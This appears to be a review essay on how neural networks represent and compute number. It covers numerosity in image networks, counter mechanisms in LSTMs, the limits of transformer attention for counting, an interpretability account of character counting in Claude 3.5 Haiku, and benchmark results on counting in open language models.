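Like people, the model underestimates number in three kinds of display. Its response was 6.0% lower for irregularly spaced dots than for regularly spaced ones, 3.0% lower for dots grouped in pairs, and 5.9% lower when dot sizes varied widely but total area stayed the same. Without the division, the model did not make these errors. A true count would be the same in each comparison, so the model is not counting. It computes a sum of local contrast that stays close to number over a certain range of displays. With very small, tightly packed dots, its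 response depended less on number and moderately on dot size and spacing.

### Early training relies on outlines

If fixed filters and division can do this much, it isn't obvious what learning adds. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) trained 144 networks without labels to model images of 5 to 32 dots. After one pass through the images, and again after 200, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations to pick which of two displays had more dots.

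The researchers fitted the regression on number, size and spacing for each network. The three weights define a direction, and the smaller its angle to a property's direction, the more closely the network's choices followed that property.

| Who compared the displays | Angle to number | Angle to total outline |
|---|---|---|
| Networks after 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |
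| 40 adults | 10.8° | 18.4° |

After one training pass, the network's choices followed total outline more closely than number. After 200 passes, they followed number more closely than outline, and more closely than people's choices did. The classifier had the same training both times, so the difference came from the network's activations. Size or spacing detectably influenced 35 of the 40 adults, so a network doesn't need a pure number signal to match human number sense.

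Zorzi and Testolin had found a similar change in their network with built-in contrast filters. Training lowered its Weber fraction from about 0.35 to 0.20 and reduced the influence of continuous visual cues.

### Number against proportion

Cho and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They tested untrained and pretrained versions of twelve architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and the image-processing part of a vision-language model. The pretrained versions had been trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The 18,000 test images contained 1 to 30 dots, each white or black, and the proportion of white dots ranged from 0 to 1. Three types of display controlled dot size, total area and the extent of the group.

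Pretraining AlexNet made almost no difference on a simple comparison task, which was to pick the display with more white dots on a black background. A linear classifier was 84.5% accurate using the untrained network's activations and 85.4% accurate using the pretrained network's.

The harder task was to pick the display with the higher proportion of white dots. Three white dots out of six is a higher proportion than six out of eighteen, but a smaller number. When count and proportion conflicted like this, untrained AlexNet was 49.9% accurate, no better than guessing, and the pretrained version was 60.6% accurate. When they agreed, the untrained version was 76.9% accurate and the pretrained version 78.9%.

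This result shows that count interfered with judgements of proportion. Cho and colleagues also tested whether proportion interfered with judgements of number, using displays that differed by a single dot. With untrained AlexNet, the classifier was right 57.4% of the time when proportion agreed with number and 58.4% when it conflicted, so conflict didn't reduce accuracy. Pretraining raised these figures to 71.3% and 68.1%. It therefore made AlexNet's number signal more precise, but it wasn't needed to keep number from being confused with proportion.

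Pretraining mattered much more for some architectures, such as the convolutional network EfficientNet-B0.

| Picking the display with more dots | AlexNet, untrained | AlexNet, pretrained | EfficientNet-B0, untrained | EfficientNet-B0, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in number | 93.2% | 95.8% | 58.9% | 96.0% |
| One dot apart, proportion agrees | 57.4% | 71.3% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
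| One dot apart, proportion conflicts | 58.4% | 68.1% | 31.7% | 76.3% |

The 31.7% accuracy is well below chance, which suggests the classifier was mostly following proportion. In all twelve architectures, pretraining improved accuracy for both number and proportion when the two conflicted.

### Angle and overlap

Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes in how the networks arrange their activations. To find the first, they averaged the activations for each number of dots over all proportions, which gave thirty points in a space with one dimension per unit. They found the one or two directions along which these points spread out most and called them the *numerosity subspace*. They found a *proportion subspace* in the same way.

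The *principal angle* is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other:

θ = arccos σ_max(*V*_Nᵀ *V*_P)

The columns of *V*_N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the number subspace, and the columns of *V*_P do the same for the proportion subspace. σ_max is the largest singular value of the product, which equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, along which number and proportion change the activations in the same way, while 90° means that the subspaces are perpendicular.

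*Overlap* measures how much the activations for different displays coincide. Cho and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations for each combination of number and proportion. They then scored the overlap between each pair of distributions from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical) and averaged the scores over all pairs. If two distributions have the same spread and their centres are *d* standard deviations apart, their overlap is exp(−*d*²/8), which is 0.61 for two standard deviations and 0.14 for four.

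| Network | Angle, untrained | Angle, pretrained | Overlap, untrained | Overlap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° | 31.6° | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4° | 24.9° | 0.694 | 0.109 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.8° | 20.6° | 0.187 | 0.073 |
| UniCL Swin-T | 18.1° | 18.8° | 0.245 | 0.146 |

The angle grew and the overlap shrank in all twelve cases. However, the last angle in the table grew only slightly, and Cho and colleagues had only one network of that type.

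To test whether this arrangement matters, they edited the activations of the pretrained networks. One edit changed the angle by up to 15° in either direction and left overlap nearly the same. The other spread out or shrank each cloud around its centre, which changed overlap but not the angle. After each edit, they fitted new linear decoders for number and proportion and recorded their accuracy. They also removed the variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much worse the decoder for the other quantity became.

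Widening the angle reduced this damage but had little effect on accuracy. More overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage. Two quantities can therefore be equally easy to decode whether or not they are independent of each other.

We would expect much of this from simple geometry. If a decoder reads AlexNet's activations exactly along the number direction, removing the proportion subspace leaves a fraction sin²θ of its signal, which is about 1% at an angle of 5.8° and 27% at 31.6°. Real decoders can read along other directions, so the removal affects them less. For AlexNet, it raised the average error in number by 3.22 dots before pretraining and by 1.97 after it. The overlap edit also has a built-in advantage, because it moves each activation towards the average for the correct combination of number and proportion, which requires knowing the right answer.

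The researchers fitted decoders to obtain all these readouts. None of the networks had an output for number or proportion, and Cho and colleagues didn't check whether the edits changed the outputs the networks did have. Their experiments show that pretraining makes number more separately available to a decoder, but not whether the networks use that information.

Photographs of objects were unnecessary. When AlexNet learned without labels from computer-generated geometric patterns, it reached an angle of 58.3° and an overlap of 0.052, both better than with photographs and labels. Training on photographs with randomly shuffled labels brought the angle down to 1.8° and raised the overlap to 0.565, which is worse than no training. Training on pure noise had nearly the same effect. Yet the noise-trained network scored 72.5% when white-dot count and proportion conflicted, higher than the network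 pretrained on photographs, a result Cho and colleagues could not explain. It scored only 52.3% when count and proportion agreed, and its decoders did no better than always giving the middle answer, so the 72.5% doesn't reflect a good sense of quantity.

### Teaching a network to name numbers

Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, studied a network that does have outputs for number. It had already learned to recognise objects, and its four layers are modelled on areas of the primate brain. They trained the whole network to name the number of dots in a display, from one to nine. They balanced dot size, total area, density and the extent of the group across conditions. Accuracy rose from 13.1% (chance is 11%) to 99.6% after 50 passes through the images.

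They tested whether the number-selective units present before training formed the basis of the new skill, and found that most did not. In the top layer, only 2.9% of these units were still selective for the same number after training. Another 17% had switched to a different number, and 80% no longer passed the test for selectivity. That test was the same kind of two-way analysis of variance that Nasr and colleagues used. Under a looser test that ignored sensitivity to display type, all the number-sensitive units in the top layer still responded to number after training, but 86% had changed their preferred number.

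Removing the units that had kept their preference left accuracy at 99.7%, while removing all the other units in the top layer reduced it to 25%. Mistry and colleagues conclude that the original units aren't critical, but the first result is weak evidence for that. The units that kept their preference made up about 0.2% of a layer of roughly 25,000, so removing them would probably have made little difference whatever they did. The second result shows that these roughly fifty units carry some information, since on their own they can be used to identify one of nine numbers correctly 25% of the time. The stronger evidence for the conclusion is that so few of the original units kept their preference.

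Training also made the tuned units in the top layer far more consistent across display types. Mistry and colleagues measured how well the order of a unit's responses to the nine numbers held up from one display type to another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. This score rose from 0.344 to 0.914 in the top layer and hardly changed in the three lower layers. When they mapped the similarities between the top layer's overall responses to the nine numbers, the numbers formed an arch. They interpret one dimension of the arch as numerical size and the other as distance from the middle of the range. The second dimension may be an artifact, because this mapping method often bends a simple line into an arch when the differences between distant items level off.

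### Learning from changes

A network can also learn about number from training without number labels. Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, imagined a child playing with a bowl of small toys. Their network received simulated images of a scene before and after an action, and learned to classify the action as adding an object, removing one or shaking the bowl. No training scene had more than three objects. In one version, the objects also varied in size and contrast, so overall brightness was a poor guide to their number.

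The network turned each image into a short list of numbers. These lists fell along a line, ordered almost perfectly by the number of objects, up to 30 objects, the most that Kondapaneni and Perona tested. They could estimate the number of objects in an image from its position on the line, using the distance between zero objects and one object as the unit. The estimates were fairly accurate but tended to be slightly too low for large numbers. Images with zero to six objects also formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers merged. This resembles people's ability to recognise small numbers of objects at a glance.

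This is better evidence of an ordered number signal than a fitted decoder would provide, because no decoder had to learn number from labelled examples. But the training did include information about number, since "put", "take" and "shake" are labels for one more, one fewer and the same. The network's internal line also extended beyond the range where its answers were accurate. It named the action with under 1% error for up to three objects, and its error rose steadily beyond that.

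D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, returned to networks that only reconstruct images, and asked how much a network must remember about an image before number becomes readable. Their networks squeeze each image into 256 values and rebuild it from them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + *β* × |*R* − *C*|

where *R* is an estimate of the information that the 256 values carry, *C* is the capacity the researchers choose, and *β* sets how strictly the network must match it. They tried 14 capacities from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), using 50,000 images of 1 to 50 squares. As capacity grew, the errors of linear readouts fell smoothly along a power curve. For comparison, they trained other networks that also had to report the number of squares.

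| Training | Average error, 50 nats | Average error, 5,000 nats | Weber fraction, 50 nats | Weber fraction, 5,000 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 5.08 | 1.71 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Reconstruct and report number | 3.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Raising the capacity helped more than adding number labels did. Networks with a capacity of 300 to 1,000 nats most closely matched the adults in Testolin and colleagues' experiment. Below that range, the readouts relied more on size than people do, and above it they relied less on cues other than number.

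D'Amato and colleagues estimate that about 511 nats are enough to record the position and size of every square in the fullest images. A network with a capacity of 5,000 nats can store practically the whole picture, so it is unsurprising that the number of squares can be recovered. The notable finding is that a *linear* readout is enough. It still worked when all the squares in an image shared one size, or when they were confined to a small circle, with average errors between 1.76 and 2.65. However, the researchers refitted the readouts on each new set of images, so the results show that number was available in every set, but not that one fixed rule could read it in all of them.

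D'Amato and colleagues also ran the 5,000-nat network in reverse, choosing internal values for a target number and letting the network draw the image. It was very accurate for small targets but drew too few squares for large ones. This test goes further than decoding because the number appears in the network's own output.

### Rising signals and tuned units

The networks that learned to reconstruct images mostly use summation coding. In D'Amato and colleagues' 5,000-nat network, many of the 256 values are high for few squares and fall steadily as squares are added. The summed response in Park and colleagues' model rises with number, as does the single quantity represented by Kondapaneni and Perona's line. Mistry and colleagues found sharply tuned units in the top layer after training with a separate label for each number. Zorzi and Testolin found both summation coding and sharply tuned units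 in one network.

In principle, a network can name exact numbers without tuned units, using just one summation unit. If the unit's activation *x* equals the number of objects, the output for each number *k* can have the score *kx* − *k*²/2. With three objects, the outputs for two, three and four score 4, 4.5 and 4, so "three" has the highest score. The same formula works for every other number and needs only one weight and one bias per output. In practice *x* is noisy, and the noise matters more when neighbouring numbers lie close together on a compressed scale.

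Experiments confirm that networks don't need strictly selective units. The number-trained network of Brandes and colleagues had almost none and still did its task well. Even in Mistry and colleagues' network, about 86% of the units in the top layer responded to both number and the type of display. The distance effect was also more than twice as strong in the layer's combined activity as in its individual selective units.

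## How does a network keep a running count?

The networks described so far processed a whole picture at once, and most produced estimates. Counting needs a running total, which a recurrent network can store in its internal state and update at each step. A transformer processes all the items in parallel and has to combine them through attention, which computes averages.

### A counter made of gates

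The usual test for a recurrent counter is a string such as *aabb*, in which some number of *a*s comes before the same number of *b*s. To accept *aabb* and reject *aabbb*, the network has to remember how many *a*s it has read. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of recurrent network, can do this. An LSTM has a list of stored values and updates each one at every step:

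new value = *f* × old value + *i* × *u*

The gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change *u* lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current letter and its previous state. If both gates equal 1, and *u* is +1 for an *a* and −1 for a *b*, the stored value is a counter.

| Letter read | *f* | *i* | *u* | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 0 |
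| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A final value of zero means that the string has equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. The string *abab* also ends at zero, so the network needs a second stored value to record that the *b*s have begun and that no more *a*s may follow.

A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a similar network, but its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1. The state therefore always stays within that range, and a GRU has to fit any count into it.

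Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten stored values, on strings with up to 100 *a*s. The LSTM handled strings with up to 256 *a*s. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many when there were more than 38 *a*s. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87.0%. A plot of the LSTM's stored values shows clear counters that rise through the *a*s and fall through the *b*s, while the GRU's values show no pattern as orderly.

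The LSTM eventually fails on longer strings because its gates never quite reach 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each *a* but down by only 0.98 for each *b*. After 100 of each, the counter is left at 1, as if one *b* were still missing. This matches the LSTM's observed mistake, which was to reject strings with equal numbers of *a* and *b* and accept strings with one extra *b*. Weiss and colleagues didn't ablate the counters, but this predictable error is fairly good evidence that the network relies on them.

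### Winding and unwinding

Some recurrent networks solve this task without a unit that goes up and down with the count. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained twenty networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next letter in strings with up to 11 *a*s. After two million letters, four networks had generalised to 12 *a*s and one to 18. Most of the others had learned only to predict the letter they had just read. After another million letters, none of the twenty could handle more than 11.

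Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activation rose with each *a*. During the *a*s, the first unit's activation jumped back and forth across a central value, landing closer to it each time. During the *b*s, the second unit's activation landed farther from the center with each jump, until the jumps were large enough to signal the end of the string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

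A network can count this way if, for example, each *a* multiplies the distance from the central value by −½ and each *b* multiplies it by −2. Starting from 1, the string *aabb* gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.5 and 1. The distance returns to 1 exactly when the number of *b*s equals the number of *a*s. But after 11 *a*s the distance is only 1/2,048, so small errors in the weights matter a lot. Wiles and Elman extended the range of their best network to 85 by adjusting the weights by hand.

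They also concluded that nobody could read the exact count from the network's state while the network was still receiving *a*s. But the state must differ for every number of *a*s that the network handles correctly, because it is the only record of them. Neither unit's activation rises or falls steadily with the count, so an ordinary tuning curve would zigzag and a linear probe could miss the count altogether. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no count.

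*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) analysed such solutions further and described them as counters in "phase space", the space of all the states a network can be in. A follow-up, *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, extended the result to networks that also copy and store counts.

### Counts that could be clocks

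While a network reads the *a*s, the count equals the number of time steps so far, so a clock that ticked at every step would work as well as a counter. Brackets are a better test because the total has to rise at each opening bracket and fall at each closing one, in whatever order they come. Suzgun, Belinkov and colleagues report in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that small LSTMs can learn to recognise balanced brackets by imitating simple counting machines.

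Experiments on networks that count objects in images often don't rule out the possibility that the network is counting time steps instead. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Recurrent Neural Network Learn to Count Things?*, trained a network to point at each blob in a picture from left to right and output the next number word each time, then "done" after the last blob. One LSTM controlled the pointing and a second produced the number words. The training pictures had 1 to 15 blobs, and the test pictures had 1 to 9. All nine networks stopped making mistakes by about 30,000 trials, although the test blobs were more uniform in size and spacing than the training blobs. Networks that had first learned to touch the blobs without counting them learned to count much faster.

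Since the network points at one blob per step, the second LSTM can get every number word right by moving one word along a memorised list each time. It needs the picture only to determine when to stop. This is close to how children count aloud, but the LSTM's state may therefore represent "fifth step" rather than "five blobs".

The same problem affects *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026). A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited between one and ten balls in turn, and an LSTM received an image and the arm's joint positions at each ball. The LSTM learned to predict the joint positions along the way and to report the number of balls at the end. With only 94 training sequences, the best network was 96.8% accurate. Comparison networks that received images but no joint positions scored between 60.6% and 77.9%.

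Of 512 LSTM units, 144 became more active as the number of balls rose, 140 became less active, and 228 did neither. The average activity of the rising and falling units closely followed the logarithm of the number. These are summation units, like those in the image networks that learned without labels. Shangguan and colleagues also found that the network's overall state moved around a loop as the arm went from ball to ball. Its final angle advanced by about 30.6° per ball, and the correlation between angle and number was 0.974.

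But every sequence with *N* balls had exactly *N* images. A state that turned by 30.6° per time step would produce the same result even if the camera were covered. The comparison networks couldn't use the number of images as a cue, because neither type was recurrent. One saw only the last image, and the other averaged the images' features, which removes that number. So we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the arm and how much from the recurrence. Shuffling the joint positions between sequences made almost no difference (96.6%). Shangguan and colleagues take this to mean that the prediction task helps by shaping how the network learns. Training a recurrent network on images alone would test that explanation, and adding images with no new ball would separate counting from timing. The researchers also didn't ablate any of the rising or falling units.

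### Why attention loses the count

Within a layer, a transformer carries no state from one item to the next. Each layer has several copies of the attention step, called *attention heads*. Each head gives every token a score, uses *softmax* to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contents.

Suppose that a text has *n* tokens, *k* of which are the letter *a*. Each *a* contributes the value 1 and every other token contributes 0. If attention is uniform, every weight is 1/*n*, so the output is

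*k* × (1/*n*) × 1 + (*n* − *k*) × (1/*n*) × 0 = *k*/*n*

The share of *a*s in *abac* is 2/4, or 0.5. In *abacabac*, which has twice as many *a*s, it's 4/8, still 0.5. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out that doubling the text leaves every average unchanged whenever attention ignores position. A transformer with only this kind of attention can compute proportions but not counts.

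One remedy is to give the network the length of the text, so that it can multiply *k*/*n* by *n*. Another is a marker token that appears exactly once, such as the token at the start of a text. Suppose that a head ignores the other letters and gives the marker γ times as much weight as it gives each *a*. The share of attention that goes to the *a*s is then

*s* = *k* / (*k* + γ)

and this rises with *k* however long the text is. A later step can recover the count as *k* = γ*s*/(1 − *s*).

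*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows that *layer normalisation* turns this signal into an angle. Transformers use layer normalisation to rescale each token's vector to a fixed length. If the marker and the *a*s write in perpendicular directions, the output has one part proportional to γ and another proportional to *k*, both divided by *k* + γ. Rescaling cancels the divisor and leaves a vector at an angle of arctan(*k*/γ) from the marker's direction.

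| *a*s | Other letters | Uniform attention, *k*/*n* | Share with a marker, γ = 10 | Angle after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 5.7° |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 11.3° |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 45.0° |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 63.4° |
| 21 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.677 | 64.5° |

In both of the last two columns, the values for neighbouring counts get closer together as the counts grow. The share changes by 0.076 between one *a* and two, but by only 0.011 between 20 and 21, so large counts are harder to recover exactly.

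### What the theorems rule out

Yehudai and colleagues study how to count the times the last word of a text occurs in it. They describe two ways to do this with one layer.

If the residual stream has at least as many dimensions (numbers per token) as the vocabulary has words, every word can have its own direction. Uniform attention then gives each word's share of the text separately, and the network can look up the one it needs. With a larger vocabulary, the directions have to overlap, so words interfere with one another. Once there are at least twice as many words as dimensions, the error on some texts of length *n* grows at least as fast as √*n*.

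The other solution works for large vocabularies. The last word attends only to copies of itself, so each of the *k* copies gets a weight of 1/*k*, and an MLP turns 1/*k* into *k*. These weights get closer together as *k* grows, from a difference of about 0.009 between 1/10 and 1/11 to about 0.0001 between 1/100 and 1/101. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP that makes all these distinctions has to get wider in proportion to the length of the text.

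They also prove a limit for transformers of any depth. It assumes fixed bounds on how strongly each part of the network can amplify differences between its inputs. The proof compares two texts that end in the same word. One contains *N* earlier copies of that word, and the other contains *N* copies of a different word with a very similar embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word at the input). The correct counts differ by *N*, but the inputs are nearly alike. For a vocabulary of *m* words and *d* dimensions, the error on at least one such text is at least

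*N*/2 − *C* / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

where *C* combines the bounds on the embeddings and on the layers.

With realistic numbers, the limit is very loose. For 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, *m*^(1/*d*) − 1 is about 0.0029, so the formula guarantees an error only when *N* exceeds roughly 700 × *C*. *C* also multiplies from layer to layer, so thirty layers that can each double a difference contribute a factor of about a billion. The theorem rules out a fixed network that counts correctly in texts of unlimited length, but it doesn't explain failures on short lists.

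Yehudai and colleagues rely on experiments for their stronger claim that exact counting is practically unlearnable with a large vocabulary. They trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions. Errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Networks with more dimensions handled larger vocabularies before their accuracy declined.

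Shaffy and colleagues remove the vocabulary problem by using only two kinds of letter and a marker. Their network has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and its readout is a weighted sum rounded to the nearest whole number. This readout can't invert the curve *k*/(*k* + γ), so the network has to make γ large enough that the curve is nearly straight. If the readout only multiplies the share by γ, the result is too low by *k*²/(*k* + γ). To count correctly up to 100, the network must keep that error below 0.5, so γ must exceed 19,900, and the readout must multiply the share by the same factor.

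The angle needs less magnification because an arc stays nearly straight for longer. A factor of 1,000 is enough to count to 100. Shaffy and colleagues calculate how long the largest weight vector must be to count up to a maximum length *L*. The required length grows in proportion to *L* without normalisation, and to *L*^(3/4) when the network can learn its own scaling after normalising. With plain normalisation it grows faster, as *L*^(3/2), because a single vector must supply all the magnification. A readout with a separate output for each number avoids this growth but must store a vector for each number.

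These results concern which weights could exist, not which ones training produces, and a real language model has many heads, layers and MLPs. Researchers have to examine such a model's internals to learn how it counts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of counting in a language model in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it continued text with a fixed line width, like an old email. To break lines in the right places, the model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. It has to infer all three from a series of tokens without labels for their lengths.

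Their main example is a passage about a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", which takes ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. That would bring the line to 52, over the limit, so the right prediction is a *newline*, the character that ends a line. If the passage describes tin, the word fits and no newline is needed. On 200 texts with various line widths, by the third line the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

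#### Ten features and a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that a separately trained network extracts so that only a few of 10 million are active at once. Ten features tracked the number of characters on the line so far. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider for larger counts. These responses resemble the tuning curves of numerosity-selective units, which also lose precision at large numbers.

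At most points on a line, two neighbouring features are active, one fading as the next grows. This suggested that the features mark out stretches of one continuous curve. To find the curve, the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among these points, and in those six dimensions the points formed a path that twists rather like a corkscrew.

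A linear probe had not revealed this curve. Fitted after the first couple of layers, it predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variation in the count. A linear probe can be this accurate if the curve advances steadily along some direction, even if the model doesn't store the count along a single direction, as a summation unit would. Similarly, the height of a point on a corkscrew is a very good predictor of how far along the wire it is, even though the wire spends most of its length going round.

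If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an *R*² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, which is enough to put many line breaks in the wrong place. A different probe, with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, also had a typical error of five, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the code is a line or a curve. Gurnee and colleagues had started the project with one-dimensional probes and patching, and report that this went badly because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

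One reason to use a curve is resolution. With 150 counts on a single line, either neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart or the largest ones need enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts reasonably distinct while keeping the activations similar in overall size. The other reason has to do with comparing two counts.

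#### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each line at the newline that ends it, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call *boundary heads*, compare this width with the current count. To score a pair of tokens, a head applies a separate set of weights to each token's list of numbers, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and adds up the products.

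If count and width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product. A count of 42 would give a product of 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, even though the second line has far more room left. No choice of weights could make the score peak when count and width are close. If they are points on curves instead, the weights can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the score does peak there.

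Suppose, as a simplification, that each character corresponds to 4° on a circle, so a width of 50 characters is at 200°. An attention head that turns the current count forward by 32°, or eight characters, produces a score equal to the cosine of the angle remaining between the turned count and the width.

| Current count | Angle after turning | Score against a width of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112° | 0.03 |
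| 30 | 152° | 0.67 |
| 42 | 200° | 1.00 |
| 50 | 232° | 0.85 |

The score peaks when eight characters remain, and the same rotation works for any line width. The model needs more than two dimensions because counts 90 characters apart would coincide on a plain circle. In Haiku, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine of about 0.25 before this rotation. After a boundary head's weights act on them, the cosine is close to 1 for counts slightly smaller than the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous newline, and this attention signals that the end of the line is near.

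One such head isn't enough to tell all the distances apart. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe responds almost equally with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two others in the same layer peak at different distances, and the sum of all three traces a curve that separates every value in the relevant range.

#### Where the count comes from

The character count also comes from attention heads, which avoid the averaging problem by using the last newline as a marker token. Gurnee and colleagues give a toy version with one head. Each token since the newline receives a fixed weight, say 0.05, and the newline receives the rest. Each token contributes its own length and the newline contributes nothing, so the output is 0.05 times the running total of characters. This works for only 20 tokens, because by then the newline's weight has fallen to zero.

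The real heads each contribute part of the count. One attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Others switch at different points. Each head in effect multiplies an approximate number of tokens by their average length, which is between four and five characters, then adjusts the result up if the recent tokens were long and down if they were short. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

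A line with more tokens nearly always has more characters too, so a model that counted only tokens would also show features that rise and fall along the line. The heads' sensitivity to token length is the best evidence that the model counts characters.

#### Newline or next word

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the likely next word. On average, it represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so each combination is roughly a point on a plane, with characters left along one axis and word length along the other. A straight line separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

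Gurnee and colleagues took such a boundary from the average activations and applied it to real text. Given one place where a newline comes next and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. They also found features that are active only when the next word would overflow the line, and these raise the probability of a newline. Other features they found lower that probability when the word just fits.

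#### Which parts they tested by intervention

Much of this account rests on reading the model's weights and activations. Interventions support some parts of it far better than others.

| Part of the mechanism | Test | Texts used |
|---|---|---|
| Character count, six dimensions | Ablation in one early layer | Number not stated |
| Character count, six dimensions | Substituting the average activations for a different count | 1 |
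| Characters remaining, two dimensions | Ablation | Number not stated |
| Characters remaining, two dimensions | Substituting the average activations for a different remainder | 1 |
| Heads that count characters | Inserting character pairs into the text | 1, with 180 different pairs |
| Boundary between newline and next word | No intervention | None |

Ablating the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a newline came next and hardly affected them elsewhere. The comparison was ablating six random dimensions. This shows that the six dimensions matter for predicting line breaks, but they could encode something other than a count.

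A more specific experiment substituted one count for another. In the aluminum passage, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the true count of 42 and added those for another count, in three neighbouring early layers. If only 30 characters were on the line, "aluminum" would fit. The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, even when only the six dimensions were changed. Altering the number of characters remaining had the same effect. The model made the mistakes expected from a false count, which is the strongest kind of evidence that it uses the count. But all of these substitutions were in a single passage.

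The counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in some computer code they also attend to the string "@@". Programmers' tools use "@@" to mark the start of a changed section, where it makes sense to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline, to which it had previously given a probability of 0.79.

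Most of the 180 pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs that occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the proposed role of these heads, although an inserted string can affect many other parts of the model. Ablating the heads one by one would be a more direct test.

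## Why do models give the wrong number when the right one can be read inside them?

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks characters well enough to break lines in the right places. Yet many language models give a wrong answer when asked how many words are in a short list, even though a linear probe can often recover the right number from their activations as they answer. Researchers have two explanations. On the *readout account*, the model has the count, but it doesn't reach the output. On the *construction account*, the model has no proper count until it writes one out in its reasoning.

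### How well current models count

Researchers can only probe models whose weights they have, so the evidence comes mostly from open models that are much smaller than the strongest commercial systems. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) uses models with at most 12 billion active parameters per token and leaves open whether frontier-scale models have the same weakness. *Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed models may use outside tools, which makes it hard to tell how well the models themselves count.

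Direct answers from open models still quickly become unreliable as the count grows. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve groups of models with and without written reasoning. They scattered up to 20 short records about cities through a long text and asked how many there were. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Across all counts and text lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The table shows some of the results for five records.

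| Model | 1,000 tokens, direct | 1,000 tokens, reasoning | 20,000 tokens, direct | 20,000 tokens, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E4B | 36.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron v2 9B | 40% | 100% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 46.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% | 70% |

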